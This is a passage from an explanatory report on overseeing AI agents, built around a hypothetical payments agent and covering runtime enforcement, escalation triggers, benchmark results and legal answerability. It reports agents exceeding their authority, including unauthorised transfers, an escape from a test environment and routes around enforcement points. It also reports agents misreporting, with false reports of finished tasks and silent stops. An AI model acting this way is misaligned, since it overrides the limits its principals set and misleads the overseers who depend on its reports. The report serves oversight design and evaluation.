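Even an edit automaton fails if it can't observe an action or can't produce an action it needs to add. For example, a server can't supply a missing delivery note or insert a password it doesn't have.

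These results are more than twenty years old, but they are proofs, so newer models don't overturn them. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined Schneider's setting to overcome several of its limitations, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a version of the theory that separates actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A supplier's emails are in the second group. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), edit automata can enforce some liveness properties, though automata with a finite number of states can enforce only a limited class of rules.

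The payments company should therefore give duties to ordinary software where it can, so that the agent can't fail to perform them. The server can record each reference, and a timer can alert a clerk two days before an unpaid invoice falls due.

### Checks that researchers have tested

A company can't learn from theory how well such checks work with a language model, and the experiments so far are small or hard to compare. AgentSpec is one system for enforcing rules from outside. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the payee limit, the trigger would be a payment request, the condition a total above 3,000 euros, and the response a referral to a clerk. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and achieved full compliance in driving scenarios, with a delay of milliseconds.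 Rules like these catch only what their writers described, which may be why some unsafe code still ran.

McCann's measurements also suggest that the checks add negligible delay. In 50 runs on one computer, an action took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. These timings don't measure whether the checks stop the right actions. The larger drawback of outside rules is probably that they make the agent less useful, as with Muruaga's banned combinations.

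Bandara and colleagues prefer to put the check in the agent's own reasoning. They compare the agent to an employee who thinks about company policy before acting. Before each important action, the software adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions, and the model has to reason about whether the action complies. It then proceeds, corrects itself or asks a person. The rules come in four layers, covering all agents, one workflow, one agent and special situations such as a supply disruption.

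They tested this on a system that orders stock for supermarkets, with ten differently worded runs of each of four scenarios:

| Proposed action | Right response | Correct runs | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 seconds |
| Submit an order for $45,000 | Ask a person | 9 of 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| Contact an unlisted supplier | Choose a listed one | 9 of 10 | 0.9 seconds |
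| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Ask a person | 10 of 10 | 0.6 seconds |

The delay hardly matters for this kind of work. It averages 0.65 seconds per call, so a copy of the payments agent making 40 calls an hour would lose 26 seconds of each hour.

The error on the large order matters more. The rule required approval for any order above $10,000, and a program that compared the order's value with that limit would have been right every time. If the payments agent made this error at the same rate, two or three of the 24 daily payments that need approval would go out without it. Ten runs are far too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. But the runs do show how the model can fail. In both incorrect runs, it had the right rules, recognised the conflict and still reasoned to the wrong conclusion.

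Bandara and colleagues conclude that rules inside the agent's reasoning produce more robust compliance than rules enforced from outside. Their experiment doesn't support this, because it compared the agent only with a version that had no rules, not with one whose rules were enforced from outside. They also present the unlisted supplier as a case where the model applied a rule beyond its wording, but the rule already limited contact to listed suppliers. They acknowledge that the model's decisions can vary from run to run, that a hostile message could persuade it to break a rule, and that anyone who needs certainty should add a fixed external check.

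The GRACE architecture keeps the check inside the agent but separates it from the model's reasoning. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into three parts. A Moral Module determines which types of action are permissible, using explicit reasons and priorities among them. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, selects a specific action. A Guard then blocks that action if it isn't of a permissible type. Baum, who also developed the idea of the normative agenda, helped design GRACE.

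In a hypothetical example, a patient tells an AI therapist that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The Moral Module has a rule to protect private data, which includes his location, so the agent does nothing. A human adviser then reports that the agent should have raised the alarm because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds this as a new reason and ranks it above privacy. Next time, the agent may call for help, and the Guard can check that the number it is about to dial is an emergency number.

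The first half of the example shows that a limit can hold perfectly and still do harm. The second half shows that when reasons are explicit, people can find the faulty priority and correct it without retraining the model. The hard part is deciding whether a specific action belongs to a permitted type. This is easy for a telephone number but much harder for a sentence meant to comfort someone, and Jahn and colleagues accept that the Guard's verdict may sometimes be only probable.

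GRACE's designers have built parts of it in two early implementations, but they have not yet measured how reliably it follows its rules or how much it reduces the agent's usefulness and speed. A company choosing a system now therefore has better evidence for simple rules outside the agent than for either kind of check inside it.

### Requiring proof before action

The most demanding kind of enforcement point would let an agent act only with a proof that the action is safe. Schneider describes a version of this idea that predates today's agents, called *proof-carrying code*. A program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys a security policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so there is no need to trust whoever wrote the program.

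*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this aim to AI. The approach requires a formal model of how the world responds to the system's actions, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

For the payments agent, some proofs would be simple. The server can prove that a payment keeps the supplier's total below 3,000 euros. To prove that the payment won't leave the company short of cash next month, it would need a model of when customers pay. To prove that an invoice is genuine, it would need a model of everything a fraudster might do. If either model were wrong, a proof based on it would be useless even if its logic were valid.

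The available proofs cover the enforcement point more than what happens outside it. McCann reports 454 computer-checked theorems, including proofs that no action can bypass the boundary in his design. They originally assumed that the computing part of the system could not act by itself, which developers ensured only by convention, and he has since worked on enforcing this technically. The theorems don't show that an allowed action is harmless. Jahn and colleagues present GRACE as a contribution to the same programme, but they have yet to settle the formal language for its types of action or generate the Guard's checks automatically from its rules. A company can reasonably ask a supplier to prove that every payment passes the enforcement point, but not yet that the payments themselves are right.

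### How limits set in advance fail

Limits outside the agent can fail too. A test environment is a set of such limits, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from one at OpenAI. Or suppose the payments company tests a new version of its agent on invented invoices, and an engineer mistakenly leaves the live bank password in the test system. The agent then sends real money. Its training is unlikely to prevent this, because the agent is doing what the company asked and may have no sign that the payments are real.

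A limit that depends on the model can fail when the model changes. Suppose an instruction is all that stops the agent from emailing people outside the supplier list, and the provider releases a new version of the model. The company should test the new version before using it, and keep the old one if the new one disobeys. But even a version that obeys in all of 300 test cases could still disobey in up to 1 per cent of similar cases.

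Anticipatory oversight therefore has its own version of the problem that afflicts reactive oversight. A clerk may miss a bad payment, and an engineer may miss a route to the bank. The engineer has more time, but the mistake applies to every payment until someone finds it, so the company needs to look for signs that a limit doesn't hold:

- The bank's statement shows a payment that is missing from the server's log. The agent, or someone else, has a route around the enforcement point.
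- The agent can read a password or token that works without the server. This is a problem even if it has never used one.
- A planted payment of 3,001 euros goes through. A limit that has never refused anything may be too loose to matter or may not be connected at all.
- The company lowers the limit in a test, and the agent's payments don't change. Baum and colleagues require behaviour to change when the agenda does, and this is a direct way to check.
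- Payments continue while the server is switched off.
- After a refusal, the agent gets the same result with another tool.
- Someone has given the agent a new tool since the last check, and nobody has added it to the rules.
- The test system and the live system have different passwords, network settings or versions of the policy, so a successful test says little about real payments.

The company should run these checks with small sums and its own accounts, first on a test system and then on the live one. If a limit fails and nobody can repair it quickly, the company can remove the tool it was supposed to control. Similarly, Baum and colleagues think a company should delay deploying a high-risk agent if effective oversight requires limits that no available mechanism can enforce.

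## Deciding when the agent must ask and when limits may be loosened

When the server blocks a payment to a new account, the company may still owe the supplier the money. Somebody has to find out whether the account is genuine, then release or refuse the payment. Baum and colleagues see escalation triggers as the main link between the two kinds of oversight, because the principal decides in advance when a person will step in and on what terms. The clerk still reacts to individual payments, but handles about 24 a day instead of 48,000 calls.

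### Choosing the triggers

Baum and colleagues suggest triggers for uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and drift across a trajectory. For payments, irreversibility should be a separate trigger, because the company can cancel a large payment scheduled for next week but not a small one that arrives within seconds.

| Trigger | Example | What detects it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A payment above 2,000 euros | The server | A small payment to a fraudster |
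| Novelty | An account the company has never paid | The server | A forged invoice from a familiar supplier |
| Irreversibility | An instant transfer | The server | An error in an ordinary transfer that nobody notices in time |
| Drift | Price differences rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent of payments | Software that counts over a month | A single serious error |
| Uncertainty | Two orders could match the invoice | The agent | An error the agent makes with confidence |

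Software outside the agent can check for all of these except uncertainty. Unlike the others, drift involves no single payment to stop, so the finance manager needs to review a sample of the payments behind the change. The manager also has to decide beforehand whether the agent may continue during the review, perhaps with lower limits.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, set four conditions for overseeing an agent while it runs. For the payments agent, they mean the following:

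- *An authority boundary*: the company has settled which payments the agent may make alone.
- *A risk-sensitive checkpoint*: the agent pauses before a risky payment leaves, but not before every database lookup.
- *An independent basis for judgement*: the clerk has evidence that doesn't come from the agent.
- *A stopping effect*: if the clerk refuses, the money stays in the account.

Public descriptions of agents often leave out safeguards such as escalation and checkpoints. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Forty clearly described how the agent used its tools, but far fewer were clear about escalation (seven), where checkpoints were placed (six) or how independent the checker was (four). One person did most of the classifying, and a system may have safeguards that its documents don't mention. A company buying an agent will therefore probably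 have to ask the provider about them.

### What the request must show

If the agent asks only "Shall I proceed?", the clerk has to work out what it is about to do. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a flight-booking agent, which should show the exact itinerary, final price, travellers affected and any restrictions before it buys a ticket.

For a payment to a new account, the clerk needs to see the amount, the old and new account numbers side by side, the invoice and order, and the clause that stopped the payment. The screen should also list the alternatives, such as paying into the old account or asking the supplier for proof. The server should fetch the documents, because a clerk who sees only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. The clerk should phone the supplier on the number in the supplier list, since a fraudster who supplies a false account number can also supply a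 false phone number.

An approval should cover only the payment shown to the clerk. Suppose the clerk approves 4,800 euros, and the agent then receives a corrected invoice for 5,200. The server should compare the outgoing payment with the approved one and ask the clerk again. The approval should also expire, perhaps at the end of the day, so the agent can't use it weeks later when the facts have changed.

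### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

The request should go to someone who can find out the answer and has the authority to act on it. A clerk can verify a bank account, but warehouse staff are more likely to know whether a disputed delivery arrived. Whoever entered a supplier's new account number shouldn't approve the first payment to it, because they could easily overlook their own typing error.

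The 24 daily approval requests arrive at about one an hour, day and night. If nobody works between five on Friday afternoon and nine on Monday morning, about 64 requests will be waiting, which is roughly two hours' work. The agent can process other invoices in the meantime, but the company has to decide how long each request may wait and what happens when that time runs out.

For payments, silence should never count as approval. An unanswered request could move to a second clerk after four working hours, and to the finance manager two days before the invoice is due. If nobody has decided by the due date, the agent does not pay and tells the supplier the payment will be late. If the queue keeps growing, the manager should add clerks or pause the agent before the clerks start approving requests without reading them.

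If an agent shuts a valve when pressure rises, waiting for approval could be worse than acting without it. A company should therefore decide, for each kind of action, what the agent does by default when nobody answers its request, and test that default by leaving a request unanswered.

### When the agent has to judge its own uncertainty

Asking costs time, so an agent should ask only when the likely harm of a mistake outweighs that cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this into a threshold. If *p* is the probability that the agent is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a mistake. The agent should then:

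*ask if p < 1 − cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake*

Suppose answering the agent's question takes a clerk two minutes, which costs 1 euro. If a wrong note on an invoice's record costs 5 euros to correct, the agent should ask when it is less than 80 per cent sure. If a wrong payment loses 600 euros, it should ask when it is less than 99.8 per cent sure. This calculation assumes that the clerk always gives the right answer, so it overstates the benefit of asking a tired one.

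To use such a threshold, the agent has to know how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models, most of them small or mid-sized. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. Their average accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent, but their escalation rates implied that they estimated it at between 76 and 97 per cent. They were overconfident in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and test condition. Larger models may estimate their accuracy better, but at a threshold of 99.8 per cent even an error of one percentage point would make the estimate useless.

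Instructions and training can help an agent decide when to ask. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake cost four times as much as asking and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 per cent. They also trained a small model to calculate the expected cost. Its choices were almost all correct when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up, and only about 84 per cent of its choices were correct. A company could therefore give its agent the measured error rate for each type of invoice instead of asking the agent to estimate its own confidence.

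### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, such as a missing definition or two contradictory requirements. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for help, but the colleague answered only questions about the gaps.

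The models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information in advance, but 5 to 39 per cent when they had to decide what to ask. In the programming tasks, the rate fell from 67–85 per cent to 1–9 per cent. The test is strict because an agent had to fill every gap in its information to solve a task.

In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 per cent of the gaps, so a clerk overseeing it would hear too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59 per cent, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. A clerk overseeing it would waste time on those and might stop reading its questions.

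The agent must be able to ask questions partway through a task, because it can't find every gap at the start. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a database task but no access to the database, it found 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore it. Similarly, the payments agent can't discover that a delivery note is missing until it opens the order.

Newer models do a little better. On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 28 per cent of all tasks, compared with 24 per cent for its predecessor. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over to a type of task they hadn't trained it on.

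Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentAbstain* whether agents stop when they should. They built 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other makes acting wrong, so it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acted or always refused would get no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent right, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high.

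The agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. In tasks where the warning sign appeared during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's reply. In a simulation, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that they had no tool to verify them.

In about 18 per cent of the runs where agents should have refused or asked, they took no forbidden action but didn't clearly tell the user that they had stopped. If this happened at the payments company, an invoice could remain unpaid without anyone knowing, which is another reason for the timer that alerts a clerk before the due date.

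Liu and colleagues ran each software-generated task only once, and models released since then may do better. Still, the results are a good reason to let the agent make extra requests when it is uncertain, but never skip a required one because it is confident. For example, the agent can ask a clerk about a 300-euro invoice it doubts, but the server should still stop a payment to a new account, however certain the agent is.

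The agent could also ask a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a small model keeps estimating its chance of success and hands over the task when doing so seems worthwhile. The method depends on accurate estimates, and the paper leaves open whether current models' signals are accurate enough. A stronger model might save the clerk some work on ambiguous invoices, but the company would still want a person to verify a new account.

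### Revising the policy

Each answer from a clerk can also show the company where its policy is incomplete. Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which people write the limits, the agent works within them, and people inspect the results and revise the limits. Inspection can reveal unwritten commitments and cases where the policy didn't settle which consideration took priority. It also gives people affected by the agent, such as suppliers, a chance to object.

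The cycle runs at several speeds. A clerk may answer one request within minutes, an auditor may look for patterns once a month, and the company may rewrite the whole policy after a merger. At every speed, the system has to meet three requirements:

- *Articulability*: people can express the limits as reasons, with their exceptions and priorities.
- *Inspectability*: people can read whole trajectories against those limits and reasons.
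- *Modifiability*: a revision reliably changes what the agent does, soon enough for the next inspection to examine the effect.

Suppose an auditor compares a month's 7,200 payments with the suppliers' own accounts and finds that the company overpaid 12 invoices. In each case the company had returned some of the goods, and the supplier had issued a credit note, a document that reduces what the company owes. The agent had followed the policy, because each invoice matched its order and delivery note. The policy didn't mention credit notes, so clause 4 didn't allow the agent to read them.

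The finance manager first writes down the reason for a new rule: the company should not pay for goods it has returned. She then adds a condition to clause 6, so that a payment needs approval if a credit note may apply. To choose the wording, she tries three drafts on the same month's payments:

| Hold a payment if | Payments held | Overpayments caught |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has issued any credit note in the past 90 days | 300 | 12 of 12 |
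| An unused credit note from the supplier cites the same order | 14 | 11 of 12 |
| An unused credit note from the supplier cites the same order or no order | 20 | 12 of 12 |

The broadest draft would take the clerk ten hours a month. The narrowest misses a credit note where the supplier forgot the order number. The last draft catches every overpayment with 40 minutes' work, but the manager chose it after seeing these 12 cases, so it may work less well on others. She therefore tries it on an earlier month, where it holds 23 payments and catches all nine known overpayments.

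The company then plants credit notes in its test system. The server should hold the matching payments and release later ones once a clerk has marked the credit as used. The manager also adds credit notes to the records that clause 10 forbids the agent to change.

When the rule takes effect, the server applies it to pending payments too and records the policy version with each payment. A week later, the auditor checks for any payments made under the old version and for new overpayments. Meanwhile, a clerk asks the 12 suppliers to deduct the earlier overpayments from their next invoices.

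### What a clean record proves

The credit-note rule tightened the policy. Loosening a limit needs stronger evidence than tightening one, because the company gives up a check that might catch the next mistake. Whether an agent gets more freedom should depend on its measured performance, not on how long it has run or how tired people are of approving its requests.

Suppose a clerk has carefully checked 3,000 payments, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong. At the earlier rate of 10 wrong payments a day, the clerk would have expected to find 125, so this agent is much better. But if one payment in 1,000 were bad, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 3,000. The calculation is:

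*(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

One in 1,000 is therefore the upper limit of what the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At 240 payments a day, that still allows about one bad payment every four days. In general, after *n* checks without a bad payment, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ *n*. Stronger assurances soon become expensive:

| Bad payments the record must rule out | Clean checks needed | Days of payments | Hours of checking |
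|---|---|---|---|
| More than one every four days | 3,000 | 12.5 | 100 |
| More than one a month | 21,600 | 90 | 720 |
| More than one a year | 262,800 | 1,095 | 8,760 |

These figures hold only if the clerk recognises every bad payment. If the clerk notices only 70 per cent of them, 3,000 clean checks are consistent with as many as one bad payment in 700, or one every three days. Approvals given out of habit provide almost no evidence. The formula also holds only if future payments resemble past ones, so a record from a period without fraud can't show how the agent will respond to the first serious fraud attempt it faces.

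The evidence also has to cover the kind of actions for which the company wants to loosen the limits. Suppose the manager wants to raise the limit for a single payment from 2,000 to 3,000 euros, and six payments a day to known accounts fall in that range. A clean record for smaller payments is weak evidence about these larger ones, and checking 3,000 of them would take 500 days.

Raising the limit would save the clerk 12 minutes a day, worth 6 euros. If the six daily payments average 2,500 euros and one in 1,000 is bad, the company could lose an average of 15 euros a day to bad payments that a careful clerk would have caught. The higher limit is worthwhile only if fewer than one payment in 2,500 is bad, and showing that would take 7,500 checks with no bad payment, or more than three years.

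A new safeguard can justify a looser limit much sooner. For example, the company could hold these payments for a day while separate software compares them with the orders and delivery notes. It could also raise the limit for one reliable supplier, keep checking a random sample, and restore the old limit after three months unless the manager renews the change. An end date also helps prevent authority creep, which Shi and DiFranzo trace to default settings and remembered permissions as well as fewer prompts.

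### When the record no longer counts

A clean record applies to the model, tools and conditions under which it was earned. A new version from the same provider can behave quite differently. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 got 49.6 per cent of the pairs right, while the newer GPT-5.1 got 40.6 per cent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy above which each model acted on its predictions more often than it escalated them. This threshold was 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano and 53 per cent for the larger GPT-5-mini.

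A new tool gives the agent new ways to fail. If the company lets it make instant transfers, its 3,000 ordinary payments are no evidence that it will make instant ones only when they are safe. A change in conditions can matter as much, such as when the company buys a foreign firm whose invoices have a different format. After either kind of change, the company should restore the original limits until it has new evidence.

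The company can gather some of that evidence quickly by running 3,000 old invoices, for which clerks already know the right outcomes, through the new version in a test system that sends no money. But the suppliers' old replies won't fit the emails the new version writes, so the company also has to watch a trial with live correspondence. Tests of the server's spending limits remain valid if nobody has changed the server or given the agent another way to pay.

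### A test of the whole arrangement

Someone who has to judge the arrangement can take one action that could do serious harm, such as a payment to a new account, and follow it from beginning to end. Shi and DiFranzo propose seven questions for this, though they don't claim that good answers certify a system as safe. The first seven below adapt theirs to payments, and the last two concern revisions and the agent's record:

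1. *Permission*: Who allowed the agent to make this payment, up to what amount and until when?
2. *Action*: Which call moves the money, and does the agent have any other way to move it?
3. *Trace*: Can an auditor connect the payment to the invoice, the policy version and the person who approved it?
4. *Checkpoint*: What holds the payment before it leaves, and does it stay there if nobody answers?
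5. *Validation*: What evidence does the clerk have that the agent neither wrote nor can change?
6. *Recovery*: How much of the money could the company get back, and how soon would someone have to notice?
7. *Contestation*: How can a supplier challenge the agent's decision, and who must reply?
8. *Revision*: When did an inspection last change a limit, and what test showed that the change worked?
9. *Record*: Does the evidence for the present limits come from this model version, with these tools and under these conditions?

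The company should answer with test results wherever it can. To check the fourth answer, it can plant an invoice on a Friday evening with a new account number that belongs to the company, then leave the agent's request for approval unanswered. If the money has left by Monday morning, the company should take away the agent's ability to pay new accounts until the company has repaired the checkpoint and repeated the test.

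## Who answers for the agent, and what the law requires

If a supplier challenges something the payments agent did, somebody has to reply. Suppose the agent emails supplier A's prices to supplier B, a competitor, and A loses a 40,000-euro order as a result. The finance manager wrote the agent's limits, but she didn't choose to send this email and had no reason to expect it. The engineers who built the agent have never heard of A or B, and the clerk on duty never saw the message.

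People usually hold someone responsible only for what that person could control and foresee. Nobody meets both conditions here, so philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap*. Baum and colleagues think the gap closes if we ask who is responsible for the agent's limits rather than for the email.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Baum and colleagues argue from the duties that come with a role. A driver has to guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuring the patient. In their view, someone who deploys an agent has to guard against the harms their role obliges them to prevent, and does so by writing the agent's limits, inspecting the results and revising the limits. After the leak, one should therefore ask whether the manager's policy protected what her role required her to protect, including suppliers' confidential prices, and whether she inspected the agent's work as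 thoroughly as the risk warranted.

The resulting responsibility is *strict moral answerability*, an idea that co-author Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher, set out in 2024. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation to people entitled to ask for one. The answerability is strict because the manager owes that explanation even if she did nothing wrong. Lawyers use "strict" in a similar way for offences that people can commit without intention, recklessness or negligence.

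Owing an answer is different from deserving blame. When A complains, the manager has several possible replies:

- She can deny that the agent caused the harm, for instance if B got the prices from someone else.
- She can argue that the harm lay outside what her role required her to prevent.
- She can justify the email, for instance if A had agreed to let B see its prices.
- She can excuse it: the email was wrong, but she could not reasonably have known about the weakness that led to it.
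- If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the wrong and apologise.

Baum and his co-authors don't try to settle the separate question of whether the company has to pay A 40,000 euros. But the manager owes A an answer even if the company can't work out why the agent sent the email, for example because logs are missing.

According to an influential account by another philosopher, David Shoemaker, the manager would not have to answer for the leak if her policy was faultless. He holds that people are answerable only for harm that reflects their judgement, so that it makes sense for them to look back and change how they decide. They must also have had a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. If nobody could have foreseen the leak, the manager had no such chance and has nothing to change about how she decides.

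Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but distinguishes two kinds. The manager had no chance to stop this email, because she didn't know about it, but she did have an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. The confidentiality of A's prices is both her reason for those precautions and the reason against sending the email. In Kiener's view, the earlier chance is enough to meet the requirement.

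The reply needs a limit, since almost anyone could have taken some precaution against almost anything. Baum and colleagues limit it to harms that the principal's role required her to guard against. There is also a practical argument for strict answerability that doesn't depend on Kiener's distinction. A can't see the company's policy, tests or logs, so if only people at fault owed an explanation, A would have to prove the fault before receiving the evidence for it.

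### One leak, four possible failures

The cause of the leak affects who has the most to explain. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which occur at different stages of writing the limits, running the agent and inspecting the results. Any of them could lead to the same email:

| Failure | How the leak happened | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The manager never wrote that the agent must keep one supplier's prices from another | The principal |
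| Translation | She wrote the rule, but the agent's settings could only allow or forbid all email, so they dropped the condition | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent received the rule correctly and broke it, and no check stopped the email | The provider |
| Inspection | An earlier leak was in the log, but nobody read it | The principal, or the provider if the log left out the text of emails |

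Two parties can each owe A a full answer. If the manager did everything her role required and the agent broke the rule anyway, she still has to explain what precautions she took, and the provider has to explain why the check failed. Baum and his co-authors reject the idea that holding one party responsible leaves less responsibility for the other. They think having too many responsible parties is easier to manage than having none. A may disagree if the manager and the provider each refer it to the other. The company should therefore answer first, because A deals with the company and probably has no contract with the provider.

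The table assumes that the provider built the controls that enforce the agent's limits. The payments company, however, owns the server that holds the bank password, so if that server lets a forbidden payment through, the company is responsible for the compliance failure.

The theory also assumes that the principal is a single person, and Baum and colleagues say that extending it to an institution would take further work. A company can come close to meeting this assumption by naming one person who has to give the answer and has the authority to change the policy. UK financial regulation already does something similar by making certain senior staff personally responsible for achieving the results the regulator requires (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*).

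### When the overseer takes the blame

Naming one person to answer for an agent can leave that person blamed for an accident they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

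Suppose the payments company asks one clerk to watch all 48,000 daily calls, which leaves 0.6 seconds for each. After the leak, the company can truthfully tell A that a person was overseeing the agent, and then discipline the clerk. Before it asks whether the clerk was careless, it should ask whether the clerk could have stopped the email, known that it contained A's prices, and stayed alert for the whole shift. If not, whoever designed the job is more responsible than the clerk. After Knight Capital's trading losses, the SEC brought its case against the firm, although a technician had missed one of the eight servers.

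Limits set in advance can shift blame to someone who doesn't deserve it. A provider might argue that every leak is the manager's mistake because she wrote the policy, even if the agent's settings couldn't express the rule she wanted. She can protect herself by keeping copies of both the policy she wrote and the rules the software applied. If the two differ, the failure came from translating her policy into the software's rules.

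### Objections to anticipatory oversight

A written policy, an inspection log and a list of revisions look like control even if none of them changes what the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and concede that their approach can't prevent it, only make it easier to recognise. Reed and colleagues see the same danger in the AI Act, because a regulator can verify that a company ran tests, filled in documents and reported incidents without judging whether any of this made the system safer.

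Companies may have a reason to keep their inspections superficial. If an auditor finds a leak and the company does nothing, the report becomes evidence against it, whereas a company that never looked can claim it didn't know. Regulators can weaken this incentive by requiring inspections and treating companies more leniently if they report their own failures. Reed and colleagues quote the UK's data protection regulator as saying that it takes such self-reporting into account.

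Another objection is that anticipatory oversight takes too much work. Baum and colleagues warn that a principal without support will fail at it even if the technology is sound. In the payments example, the daily approvals take 48 minutes, the flags from a two-stage screen take about 8 hours and the 2 per cent sample takes 32 hours. The total is about 41 hours a day, or five full shifts, which could cost more than running the agent. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The columnist, who works for the database company MongoDB, wants banks to find out whether each checkpoint catches serious problems or only adds delay.

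The theory is also incomplete when several principals share an agent, a case Baum and his co-authors leave for later. Suppose the finance department wants the agent to pay every invoice on the last permitted day, while the purchasing department wants it to pay a scarce supplier early. If both can instruct the agent, it has to choose between their instructions, and neither department has authorised that choice.

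Agency law, the law on people who act for others, has long dealt with similar cases. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that it covers agents who serve several principals and agents who appoint subagents. An agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The company could likewise require both departments to sign one policy, and forbid the agent to create subagents without permission.

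Agents that belong to different companies are a harder problem, because no principal controls them all. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may settle on the same strategy without an agreement between their owners. Suppose 100 customers of a small supplier use such agents, and all 100 agents withhold payment after the same false rumour. Each agent stays within its limits, but the supplier runs out of cash. None of the 100 managers could predict this from her own company's records.

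Finally, the people with the most at stake may have no say in the limits on an agent. The payments policy puts small suppliers first when there is a queue, but the company never asked them whether they would prefer a fixed payment date. Kolt argues that making an agent faithful to its user is too narrow an aim, because the agent can serve that user at other people's expense. Baum and colleagues want those people to be able to challenge the agent's actions, and accept that this requires recognised standing and resources as well as readable records.

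A supplier that earns half its income from the company may still keep quiet about a late payment. Before the policy takes effect, the company could therefore ask several suppliers to comment on the clauses that affect them. It could also let a trade association pass on complaints without naming the supplier.

### Deployments that should wait

Baum and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent should not run until people can express its limits as reasons, check its behaviour against them and reliably revise them. They take the evidence on existing agents, such as the false reports of finished tasks described in *Agents of Chaos*, as a sign that current systems don't yet meet these conditions, and they would postpone such deployments rather than lower the standard.

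Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond any preset constraints, and think systems that people keep some control over offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

The payments agent would be acceptable by that second standard, because it can't write its own tools and a server limits what it pays. Whether it is acceptable by the first depends on the action. The company can test a spending limit thoroughly, but it has no equally reliable way to stop a misleading email. The company could let the agent make small payments now and have a clerk send the emails until there is a better way to check them.

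Waiting to use agents also has a downside, because people do the work in the meantime and they make mistakes too. Reed and colleagues account for this by suggesting that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already sets a similar standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For agents, however, an average error rate can be misleading. Fifty clerks who each make one mistake a month will probably make different mistakes on different days, whereas fifty copies of an agent can all make the same mistake in the same minute.

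### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The payments agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't include paying suppliers' invoices. An agent that rejects job applicants would be, because the list includes recruitment.

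Even for that agent, the duties don't apply yet. After a postponement in 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. To prepare, companies can consult a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces the wording of the law. The table summarises it and applies it to the recruitment agent:

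| Paragraph | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | A recruiter can follow the agent's decisions on a screen |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The recruiter looks for discrimination as well as errors |
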